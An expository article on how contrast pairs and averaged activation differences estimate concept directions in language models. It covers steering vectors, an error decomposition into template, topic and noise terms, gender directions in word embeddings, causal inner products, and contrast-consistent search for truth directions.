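# Contrast pairs and averaged activation differences: what context they cancel and what they leave

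## How subtracting paired activations removes context, and what averaging adds

A contrast pair is two texts that differ in one concept and as little else as possible, for example "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Researchers use contrast pairs to find out how a large language model represents a concept internally. They run both texts through the model, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally) for each, and subtract one set from the other. Most methods average these differences over many pairs. The average estimates the concept direction, which is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Researchers can use this direction to detect the concept in new text or to push the model's output towards or away from the concept.

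Subtracting the activations in a single pair removes whatever the surrounding text contributes equally to both members. Averaging the differences across pairs reduces the part of the concept's own effect that varies from one text to another. Neither step removes anything else that changes with the concept in every pair.

### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand of them) for each token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses information from the tokens read so far to compute an update, which is added to the vector. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. For "a chef is happy", a researcher might record the activation at the fifteenth layer and the last token, where the model has processed the whole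 sentence. Subtracting the activation for one member of a pair from the activation for the other gives a difference vector.

The chef sentences come from *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), which builds 100 text pairs per concept from a template, a fixed wording with a gap for the subject. Each of 100 subjects, such as a chef, a teacher or a coach, gives one pair of sentences that differ only in the last word.

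The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a version based on pairs, in which a concept's difference vectors all lie in one shared subspace and a linear probe can measure the concept. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. The survey notes that some features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, have no natural opposite, so it is unclear what to pair them with.

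Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations during text generation to change the model's behaviour. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises the usual methods. Contrastive Activation Addition takes the mean of the difference vectors at one layer and the last token, and adds that mean at every position during generation. Representation Engineering instead applies principal component analysis (PCA) and takes the first component, the direction along which the vectors vary most. In 2023, Turner and colleagues used one pair and no averaging.

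### What subtraction cancels

Suppose that an activation is a sum of parts. Let s stand for the version of the text (+ for happy, − for sad), t for the template and n for the topic, which in the chef example is the subject of the sentence. Then

h_s(t,n) = μ + c_s + m(t,n) + i_s(t,n) + e_s(t,n)

Here μ is a baseline common to every activation at that layer and position, and c_s is what the version contributes in every text. The main effect of context, m(t,n), is what the template and topic add equally to both versions. The interaction, i_s(t,n), is the part of the version's contribution that depends on the template or the topic. The noise, e_s(t,n), is whatever is specific to that one text. A model produces practically the same activations each time it reads the same text, so the noise is mostly quirks of wording. It is random in the ordinary sense only when the model samples a reply and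 researchers record activations from that reply.

The vocabulary comes from analysis of variance (ANOVA), which splits variation by its sources. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) applies the same split to neural recordings. Time and stimulus interact if the effect of time on a neuron's firing differs between stimuli.

Subtracting the two versions of the same text gives

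h_+(t,n) − h_−(t,n) = (c_+ − c_−) + (i_+ − i_−) + (e_+ − e_−)

Subtracting one activation in a pair from the other removes both μ and m(t,n) exactly, even with a single pair. For example, suppose each activation has two numbers and the baseline is (1, 1). Let "chef" add (6, 0), "teacher" add (0, 7), "happy" add (0.5, 1) and "sad" subtract (0.5, 1). The happy chef is then at (7.5, 2) and the sad chef at (6.5, 0), while the happy teacher is at (1.5, 9) and the sad teacher at (0.5, 7). The chef activations are far from the teacher activations, but both happy-minus-sad differences are (1, 2). If happiness added an extra (0, 0.5) for chefs alone, the chef difference would be (1, 2.5), and subtracting within that pair would not show which part was specific to chefs.

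Cancelling context matters because context is a large part of real activations. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) splits the activations of GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2 into a global mean, a part for the token's position, a part for the surrounding text, and a residual. The context parts cluster by topic. In GPT-2 on web text, their average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) was 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters. Subtracting the activations of sad sentences about teachers from those of happy sentences about chefs would therefore leave some of this topic structure along with the emotion.

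In the same decomposition, the position part was large in GPT-2, with a magnitude 0.84 times that of the centred activations on web text, though only 0.14 times in Llama 2. Subtraction cancels it only if researchers read both members of the pair at the same position. If one version is always two tokens longer and they read the last token of each, every difference vector will still contain an effect of position.

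*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a difference without matched pairs, between the average activation at boundaries between reasoning steps and the average during routine execution. Boundaries tend to fall at harder or more uncertain points in the reasoning, so the context term does not fully cancel, and the result carries information about the question's subject and difficulty. The method estimates such question-specific directions from the questions alone and then removes them.

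In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately skewed the topics in their data. For each of ten concepts, they compared a dataset with natural topic proportions to one in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic cluster. They built each vector by subtracting the mean of all classes from a class mean. On the skewed dataset, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583. If they had instead used matched pairs, with both examples on the same topic, the subtraction would have cancelled the topic's main effect without anyone having to identify the topic.

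### What averaging reduces

The difference vector still contains more than the concept. Sorting the rest by where it comes from gives

d(t,n) = δ + κ + α_t + β_n + ε_tn

The vector δ is the difference due to the concept. The confound vector κ is anything else that changes in the same way in every pair. The interaction α_t depends on the template; for example, a model might represent happiness differently in a plain statement and in reported speech. The interaction β_n depends on the topic; a model might represent happiness differently for a clown and a judge. The rest, ε_tn, is specific to one combination of template and topic and includes the noise.

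Now cross T templates with N topics, so that every topic appears in every template and there are TN pairs. The average difference vector is

d̄ = δ + κ + (1/T) Σ α_t + (1/N) Σ β_n + (1/TN) Σ ε_tn

Assume that the α_t, β_n and ε_tn are independent draws with mean zero, and write σ_α², σ_β² and σ_ε² for their expected squared lengths. The error of the estimate is d̄ − δ. Its squared length multiplies out into squares and cross products. Every cross product has expectation zero, because the draws are independent and average to zero, and only the squares remain. The template term is a sum of T independent vectors divided by T, so its expected squared length is T·σ_α²/T², or σ_α²/T. The same step for the other two terms gives

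E|d̄ − δ|² = |κ|² + σ_α²/T + σ_β²/N + σ_ε²/(TN)

Adding topics does nothing to the template term, and adding templates does nothing to the topic term. Let σ_α² = 4, σ_β² = 9, σ_ε² = 16 and κ = 0:

| Templates | Topics | Pairs | Template term | Topic term | Remainder | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 29 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 4.025 |
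| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.016 | 0.506 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.396 |

A thousand pairs from one template leave an error of 4.025, hardly better than a hundred pairs from the same template. A thousand pairs from ten templates and 100 topics leave an error of 0.506, about an eighth as much. For a fixed number of pairs, the error is lowest when the template and topic terms are roughly equal, which for a thousand pairs means using about 21 templates and 47 topics.

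Whether 4.025 is large depends on the length of δ. Suppose |δ|² is 4. Random error in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so the cosine similarity between the estimate and δ is about 0.71 with one template and 0.94 with ten.

Statisticians often quote a simpler rule, that the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of samples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves it for a difference of means where the random examples are independent draws. Pairs that share a template are not independent, but the rule would hold here if every pair had its own template and topic. A thousand such pairs would leave an error of 29/1,000, or 0.029.

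The shortfall does not show up in the spread of the difference vectors, because α_t is the same in all thousand vectors from one template. A researcher who estimated the error from that spread would get (9 + 16)/1,000 = 0.025, when the true figure is 4.025. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that averaged vectors stabilize as the number of pairs grows. The model predicts this for a single template, but the average stabilizes at δ + κ + α_t, not δ.

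The same problem arises in other fields. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses an error formula of this form for benchmark scores, with test items in place of topics and prompt wordings in place of templates. In simulations, conventional confidence intervals missed the true value more often as the number of items grew, because adding items does not reduce the variance from prompts and judges. Similarly, according to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), when language models grade other models, adding questions does not reduce the part of the error that comes from the choice of judges. In brain imaging, *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* criticizes analyses that treat participants as a sample from a population but ignore the variation among stimuli.

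Single-template designs are nonetheless common. The chef pairs use one template for 100 subjects, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) puts about 50 pairs per behaviour through one shared template.

### How large the interactions are

The numbers 4, 9 and 16 are invented, and real values have to be measured. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the terms of the formula in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*. For each of 20 concepts in three models, they crossed 5 prompt pairs with 100 questions, scaled every difference vector to length one, and ran an ANOVA. Prompt pairs, which serve as the templates here, accounted for 16% of the variance and questions for 42%. The remaining 42% was specific to combinations of prompt pair and question. They call this remainder the interaction, and it corresponds to ε in the formula above.

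These are shares of the spread among the 500 difference vectors, not of the error in their average. The standard correction for small samples turns the three shares into variances of roughly 0.20, 0.32 and 0.53. To get each source's contribution to the error, we divide its variance by its count (5, 100 or 500), which gives 0.040, 0.003 and 0.001. About nine tenths of the error therefore comes from the prompts, although they are the smallest source of variation, because there are only five of them. These figures are rough, since the shares are themselves averages over layers and concepts, but they affect how to read one conclusion of Robertson and colleagues, who reweighted the five prompts, saw the steering score move by 0.1 points out of 100, and judged the prompt effect too small to matter. Reweighting the same five prompts cannot show how much the score would have changed with another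 twenty.

The template term also varies a good deal between concepts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), vectors built from the same 250 samples under different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Two such vectors share δ + κ and little else, so their cosine should be about |δ + κ|² / (|δ + κ|² + σ_α²). The template variance is then about one sixth of |δ + κ|² at a cosine of 0.86 and about thirteen times |δ + κ|² at 0.07. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) extracted a vector from each of eight templates per task. The first principal component explained, on average, 0.80 of the variation for reversing a word and between 0.42 and 0.47 for giving synonyms or naming the colour of an object.

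Disagreement between templates does not necessarily make steering worse. The prompt types with such different vectors steered about equally well, and word reversal, where the templates agreed most, had almost no steering success on most models. Much of α_t may lie in directions that hardly affect the output. If so, the formula overstates the practical harm, but it still describes how far the vector is from δ, which matters for interpreting the direction.

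The formula also explains why, in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), adding contrastive examples made the raw averaged difference smaller even though steering improved. The expected squared length of d̄ is |δ + κ|² plus the three interaction terms, so a small sample gives a vector that is too long, and adding pairs shortens it by removing error.

### The mean and the first principal component

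PCA on difference vectors may not give the same direction as the mean. PCA usually starts by subtracting the mean, which here is the estimate of δ + κ. That leaves α, β and ε, so the first component is the direction in which the differences vary most across contexts. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) works through the ideal case in which every pair has the same difference vector. The mean recovers that vector exactly, but PCA can't find a direction because the differences have no variance.

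Robertson and colleagues in effect tested this. They averaged the difference vectors for each question, subtracted the overall mean, and steered with the leading direction of what was left. Its cosine similarity with the ordinary averaged vector was between 0.04 and 0.12, and the steering score fell by 18.8 points on average. Researchers who want PCA to find the concept can leave the difference vectors uncentred, or reverse the sign of a random half of them, so that δ becomes a source of variation. If δ + κ is long compared with the interactions, the first component then lies close to it.

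### Limits of a single vector

Averaging more pairs makes the estimate of δ more precise but doesn't reduce how much the difference vector varies between contexts. In a new template with a new topic, the expected squared distance between the model's difference vector and δ is σ_α² + σ_β² + σ_ε², which is 29 in the worked example. Robertson and colleagues found that concepts whose direction rotates more from question to question tended to have lower best steering scores (rank correlation −0.46).

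In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) asked, for 50 concepts in four models, which direction at a given activation would most raise the probability of words that express each concept. That direction varied substantially across contexts, and a vector poorly aligned with it could even suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

### Confounds

The term |κ|² is not divided by any count, so adding data does not reduce it. If |κ|² is 1 in the worked example, the error is 5.025 with one template and 1,000 topics, 1.506 with ten templates and 100 topics, and 1.013 with a million pairs from 1,000 templates and 1,000 topics. If δ has length 2 and κ is at right angles to it, the average settles about 27 degrees away from the concept direction. With more data, the average only varies less around that wrong direction.

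Every sentence in the chef pairs ends in "happy" or "sad", so an activation at the last token also reflects differences between the words themselves, such as their spelling and how common they are. If some pairs instead use "cheerful" and "gloomy" and others use "glad" and "miserable", these confounds vary from pair to pair and become an interaction, which averaging can reduce. Pleasantness is harder to remove because all the happy words share it. To separate it from happiness, a researcher would need pairs in which the two do not go together.

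If a design uses only one template, α_t is effectively a confound, because it too is identical in every pair. Some researchers avoid pairs for this reason. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) instead takes the activation for a word and subtracts a baseline representing what all words have in common, which keeps out artefacts of particular prompts. However, nothing then cancels the context specific to that word.

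### Which population the average refers to

The interactions average to zero only over a particular population of templates and topics, because δ is defined as the concept's mean effect over that population and α_t as one template's departure from that mean. The mean therefore depends on the population. For example, if the templates in a sample are all short statements, and the concept's effect in questions differs by a fixed vector γ, then the mean effect for questions is δ + γ. An average over statements will not converge to δ + γ, however many statements are sampled. The error formula does not include this difference, since it measures distance from the mean for statements.

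Real shifts of this kind can be large. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) also reports that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. A factuality direction computed from isolated sentences may therefore not apply within a conversation.

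Broadening the population also has a difficulty. Messing requires that all prompt variants measure the same construct before anyone averages over them. If open-ended and multiple-choice prompts give almost perpendicular vectors, their average may describe neither format well, and it is doubtful that there is a single δ to estimate.

### Where the additive model can fail

Any grid of difference vectors splits exactly into an overall mean, a departure for each template, a departure for each topic and a remainder, whatever the network computes. Nonlinear computation makes the interactions in the remainder larger. Only the assumptions about sampling can fail, and independence is the most fragile. Templates written by one person or one language model tend to resemble each other, so their departures from the mean may be correlated. If the correlation between any two templates' departures is 0.2,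 the template term in the worked example is 1.12 with ten templates, compared with 0.4 under independence, and adding more templates cannot bring it below 0.8.

Normalization layers are a known source of interactions. Before each block in GPT-2 receives an activation z, LayerNorm computes (z − mean(z))/std(z), where the mean and standard deviation run over the numbers in z, and then applies a learned scale and shift. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) shows that this operation is linear, apart from the constant shift, if the standard deviation stays fixed. But the standard deviation depends on everything in the activation, including context. Llama and many other newer models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which subtracts no mean, has no learned shift and divides by the root mean square of the numbers in z. That divisor also depends on the whole activation.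 Suppose the concept changes one number by 2 in every text. The next block receives a change of about 2 in a context where the standard deviation is 1, but only about 0.5 where it is 4. The block's output goes back into the activation, so a pure main effect of context at one layer becomes an interaction at the next.

Researchers often avoid this problem by treating the standard deviation as a constant, as in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). This reproduces the output for the given text but does not show what would happen if the context changed. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) shows explicitly that the token and position components remain coupled through their joint standard deviation, even after everything else separates. Normalization also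 limits steering. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that the combined response of the later layers stays bounded however large the added vector is, so doubling the vector does not double its effect.

How badly additivity fails depends on the layer. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small models on synthetic sequences and measured how much of the explained variation in activations came from an interaction between the task and the current token. For sequences of dice rolls, the share was at most 1.3% in every layer. For sequences in which each token depended on the one before, it was below 2% in the first three of six layers, 12.5% in the fourth, and 42% and 51% in the last two. The rise may begin at a different point in large language models, so researchers have to measure the sizes of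 α, β and ε at the layer the vector comes from.

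## Word pairs that differ in one attribute

Researchers subtracted word vectors years before they subtracted the activations of large language models. The vectors come from a word embedding, a table that gives each word one vector, whatever sentence the word appears in. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe compute these vectors based on which words occur near each other in a large body of text. In the pair "king" and "queen", the two words take the place of the two texts, gender is the concept that differs, and the role of monarch is the topic they share. There is no template, because the vectors do not depend on a sentence.

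Mikolov and colleagues (2013) observed that the vector difference between "woman" and "man" is close to that between "queen" and "king". A program can therefore solve analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to ..." by computing king − man + woman and finding the word nearest to the result.

Success on such analogies is weaker evidence for a common direction than it seems. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) points out that plural nouns tend to lie close to their singulars, so a program can find the right plural just by returning a near neighbour. Reversing an analogy also changed the accuracy substantially, although the difference vector was the same apart from its sign. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) separate two reasons why differences between countries and capitals might align. One is that every difference subtracts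 a city from a country, which would be true even if France were paired with London and China with Ottawa. The other is a regular relation between each country and its own capital. Using measures that distinguish the two, they found that several popular embeddings do encode regularities.

The mean of the differences equals the mean of one list of words minus the mean of the other, so pairing "king" with "woman" and "man" with "queen" gives the same result as pairing "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". Matching words by role still matters, because it balances the roles across the two lists and shows how much the difference varies from role to role. That variation can be large for single words. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka attribute the weakness of single differences to the idiosyncrasies of individual words in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, and got better results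 by averaging over several pairs.

### The gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) looked for a gender direction in a 300-dimensional word2vec embedding trained on Google News. They scaled every word vector to length one and used ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male.

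They first centred each pair. If a pair has vectors a and b, its mean is (a + b)/2, and subtracting the mean from each word leaves (a − b)/2 and −(a − b)/2. Whatever the two words have in common, such as being a parent, drops out. They then applied PCA to the centred vectors. Writing d_i for the difference vector of pair i, the matrix that PCA analyses is

C = ½ Σ [(d_i/2)(d_i/2)ᵀ + (−d_i/2)(−d_i/2)ᵀ] = ¼ Σ d_i d_iᵀ

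The first component is the unit vector u that maximises Σ (u · d_i)². Each difference appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the gender difference that the pairs share counts as variation and PCA can find it.

The first component explained most of the variance in the ten difference vectors after each was scaled to length one. In the same analysis of ten random unit vectors, the shares averaged 10% and declined gradually. For unit vectors, the first component's share is the average squared cosine similarity between the component and the differences, so a share above one half means a typical (root-mean-square) cosine above 0.71. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) report that for gender pairs in word2vec, GloVe and FastText embeddings, the first component explains about 48% of the variance and the first five explain nearly 80%.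 The differences therefore have one dominant direction in common but are far from parallel.

### What a word pair holds fixed

Bolukbasi and colleagues simplify the ideal case by treating "grandmother" as "wise" plus "gal" and "grandfather" as "wise" plus "guy". Subtraction removes "wise" and leaves gender. A good pair holds role, generation and part of speech fixed, and it also cancels oddities that both words share. In the Google News embedding, even "male" lies on the female side of the gender direction, though not as far as "female", perhaps because of phrases like "male nurse". Centring the pair removes this shared shift.

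Subtracting one word's activations from the other's does not cancel meanings that only one of them has. "Man" is also an exclamation, a verb and a word for people of either sex, and "grandfather" is also a legal verb, while "grandmother" is not. These extra meanings vary from pair to pair, so averaging over many pairs reduces their effect. The two words can also differ in register, the level of formality. "Guy" is ordinary casual English, while "gal" sounds dated.

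Word frequency is harder to control because researchers can't choose how often English speakers use each word. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested its influence in *Double-Hard Debias* by duplicating the sentences that contain "boy" and retraining GloVe on the enlarged text. The length of the boy–girl difference changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for man–woman, and its cosine similarities with the other differences also changed. If the male word is more common in most pairs, part of this frequency effect is confounded with gender.

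Stereotypes confound nearly every pair, because texts use "she" and "he", or "mother" and "father", in different social settings. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words with stereotypical associations, such as "sewing". They then classified each word by which member of a pair it was closer to. Averaged over the ten pairs, accuracy was about 88% for the definitional words and 86% for the stereotypical ones. The difference vectors hardly separate the two kinds of gender association, so averaging them won't either.

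The choice of pairs affects any measurement that uses them. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) found that bias measures based on gendered pairs are not robust. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) found that researchers often reuse word lists outside the context they were developed for, and that social biases and linguistic features in the lists can carry over into the results.

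### Gender information outside the direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to find the gender direction so they could remove it. Their method sets the gender component of every neutral word to zero and places each neutral word at equal distances from the two members of a gendered pair. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, then tested how much gender information remained. They took the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words, based on their original projection on he − she, and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into two groups. The groups matched the original associations with 92.5% accuracy, down from 99.9% before the removal. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly associated words and tested it on another 4,000. Its accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 98.3% on the original embedding.

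A word's neighbours help explain this. After the removal, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The share of male-associated words among a profession's neighbours still correlated with the profession's original gender association at 0.61, down from 0.75.

These results refute the idea that a word's gender associations all lie along one line, but they do not show that the averaged direction is a poor estimate of the shift between matched words. "Nurse" and "captain" are not a matched pair, because they also differ in topic. A classifier can use topic to guess a word's gender association, because the two are correlated in the training text. Subtracting within matched pairs is meant to cancel topic information, so removing even a perfectly accurate gender direction would leave that information in the word vectors.

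Some of the remainder could still come from error in the direction. If an estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the true direction, removing it leaves a component about a third as long as the original gender shift. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation when they removed a component of the embedding that they linked to word frequency, and then removed gender. They tested the embeddings in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. On one of two sentence types, the system scored 19.7 points higher on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones with the ordinary method, but only 7.7 points higher with theirs. However, they chose the component whose removal made Gonen and Goldberg's clustering least accurate, so it may have contained stereotyped topics as well as frequency.

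Kresin and colleagues found that removing more directions from the pairs did not solve the problem. Removing the first component brought the average gender projection of neutral words almost to zero. As they removed more components, a separate measure, which compares similarities between sets of words, changed slowly and irregularly, while the embedding became steadily more distorted.

### Counterfactual pairs

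Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave word pairs a formal definition and applied them to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. A language model of this kind has an output vector γ(y) for every token y. It turns the preceding text x into a context vector λ(x), and the probability of the next token is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

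The output vectors resemble a word embedding, since each token has just one.

They define a concept as a variable that the context influences, that influences the output, and that can change in isolation. A counterfactual pair consists of two outputs, Y(0) and Y(1), that differ only in the value of the concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because they cannot vary independently.

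A concept has a linear representation in the output vectors if every difference γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) is a positive multiple of one vector, γ̄. The differences may vary in length but not in direction. Such a vector also works as a probe. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels the normalising constant, which gives

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x) · γ̄

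where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. A trained probe could learn more than this. If French text were mostly about men, a probe for language might pick up gender as well, whereas counterfactual pairs exclude that correlation by definition.

In practice, the differences are only roughly parallel, so Park and colleagues estimated γ̄ as the mean difference over all pairs, scaled to length one. They did this for 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capital cities, translations and word frequency, with between 4 and 63 pairs each. They could use only words that are single tokens in Llama 2. "Princess" splits into "prin" and "cess", so it has no vector of its own. Some tokens are also fragments of unrelated words, which Park and colleagues describe as a large source of noise. The French word "est", for example, also appears in "estuary" and "estrange".

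To test whether the differences between paired words align, Park and colleagues left out one pair at a time, estimated the direction from the others, and projected the omitted difference onto it. Leaving the pair out matters most when there are few pairs. For example, four unrelated difference vectors of equal length, all at right angles to each other, would each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with their average. For comparison, Park and colleagues also projected the differences between 100,000 random word pairs.

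For 26 of the 27 concepts, the omitted differences aligned with the estimated direction much more than the random ones did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats", which had 13 pairs. They conclude that this relation does not appear to have a linear representation.

The comparison with random words doesn't show which of the two explanations that Fournier and colleagues distinguish accounts for the other concepts passing. In the relation between a thing and its colour, such as "ant" and "black", every second word is a colour, so the differences would share a direction even if the colours were shuffled. Parts of things are a much less uniform class, which may be why the relation between a thing and its parts failed. Shuffling the second words within each concept would be a stricter comparison.

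Other experiments tested whether the averaged directions have the expected effects. The French-to-Spanish direction separated contexts from French and Spanish Wikipedia, even though these were not matched pairs. The gender direction did not separate them. Adding a vector derived from the gender direction to the context "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

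### Why the inner product matters

Measuring alignment requires an inner product, which defines projections, lengths and angles. The usual Euclidean one multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, but Park and colleagues show that training gives no reason to prefer it. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but can change the angles between difference vectors.

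For example, suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Multiplying the second coordinate of every output vector by 3 and dividing that of every context vector by 3 leaves the model's predictions unchanged. But the differences become (3, 3) and (3, −3), and their cosine similarity falls to 0.

Park and colleagues therefore look for a causal inner product, one under which causally separable concepts are at right angles. They assume that if someone draws a token at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept gives little information about its value on a separable one. This narrows the possibilities without settling on a single inner product. They choose the simplest,

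⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. Directions in which tokens vary a great deal now count for less. Suppose that in the example the variances of the two coordinates are 9 and 1, with no covariance. The inner product of the two differences is 9/9 − 1/1 = 0. After the stretch both variances are 9, and the result is 9/9 − 9/9 = 0 again. The same holds for any A, because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors. This makes the held-out test independent of an arbitrary choice of coordinates, although its result still depends on the choice of inner product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the broader point that versions of the linear representation hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as the same.

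The choice of inner product mattered more for some models than for others. In Llama 2, most separable concepts were nearly at right angles even under the Euclidean inner product. But the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many unrelated concepts, and the causal inner product greatly reduced this overlap. In Gemma 2B, a smaller model from Google, only the causal inner product reflected the relations between concepts. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a method that searches for features without pairs found no meaningful ones in the output vectors until the vectors were rescaled using the causal inner product.

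Orthogonality alone is weak evidence that an inner product captures meaning. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2, two random directions are typically nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that findings of orthogonality in related work on categories and hierarchies of concepts are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. The held-out test is less open to this objection because it measures alignment, which random directions rarely show.

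Single-token pairs also limit which concepts researchers can study. According to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), one pair of tokens can correspond to several concepts, and a concept such as truthfulness has no specific token pair.

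## Yes and No answers to the same question

With a pair such as "king" and "queen", researchers know which word is male, so they can subtract in the same order every time. This is harder with true and false statements, because researchers may not know which is which. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using correct answers. They argued that a model trained to imitate people, or to write text that people rate highly, may output falsehoods even when its activations contain information about what is true. Human labels would not help with questions that people can't answer.

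Contrast-consistent search (CCS) completes each question twice, once with each of two opposite answers. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true. For film reviews the two answers are "positive" and "negative", and for some other tasks they are "choice 1" and "choice 2". CCS then searches for a direction that separates the true completions from the false ones, without labels showing which are which.

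### Why plain averaging cannot find truth

Both completions contain the same question in the same template, so subtraction cancels the main effect of context, as it does for any contrast pair. Two differences are left: one completion ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Let w be the difference due to the answer word (Yes minus No) and δ the difference due to truth (true minus false). Let z_n be 1 if the correct answer to question n is Yes, and −1 if it is No. Leaving out interactions and noise, the Yes-minus-No difference vector for question n and the average of these vectors are

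d_n = w + z_n δ

d̄ = w + z̄ δ

where z̄ is the mean of the z_n. If half of the correct answers are Yes, z̄ is zero and the average is exactly w. Averaging has then removed the concept and kept the confound.

For example, let w = (4, 0) and δ = (0, 2), and take four questions, two with the correct answer Yes and two with No. The difference vectors are (4, 2), (4, 2), (4, −2) and (4, −2), and their average is (4, 0).

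A researcher who knew the answers could reverse the sign of every difference where the correct answer is No. Each vector would then be δ + z_n w, so in a balanced dataset the answer-word terms would cancel and the average would be δ. This average equals the mean activation of the true completions minus that of the false ones. CCS is meant for cases where nobody has these labels.

### Normalizing the Yes and No groups separately

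Burns and colleagues remove w by computing the mean activation of all the Yes completions and the mean of all the No completions, and subtracting each mean from its own group. The difference vectors lose their average and become

d̃_n = (z_n − z̄) δ

After centring, the differences in the example are (0, 2), (0, 2), (0, −2) and (0, −2). They still average to zero, but they fall into two groups on opposite sides of zero, and the line through the groups is the truth direction. The mean contains only the confound, so centring preserves the concept, whereas it discards the concept when every pair has the same sign.

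Burns and colleagues normalize each template separately. The word "Yes" may affect the activations differently after "Does this imply that ..., yes or no?" than after some other wording, and subtracting a separate mean for each template removes this variation along with w. The direction for truth may also differ between templates. Normalization doesn't remove this difference, so they train on all the templates together to find one direction that works for all of them.

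Normalization works well only if the correct answers are balanced between Yes and No. Truth contributes a variance of (1 − z̄²)|δ|² to the normalized differences. If nine in ten correct answers are Yes, z̄ is 0.8 and only 36% of the variance remains. Pairs whose correct answer is Yes are then at 0.2δ and those whose correct answer is No are at −1.8δ, so a little noise can push a pair from the larger group across zero. If every correct answer is Yes, none of this variance remains, because truth and the answer word are confounded and normalization removes both.

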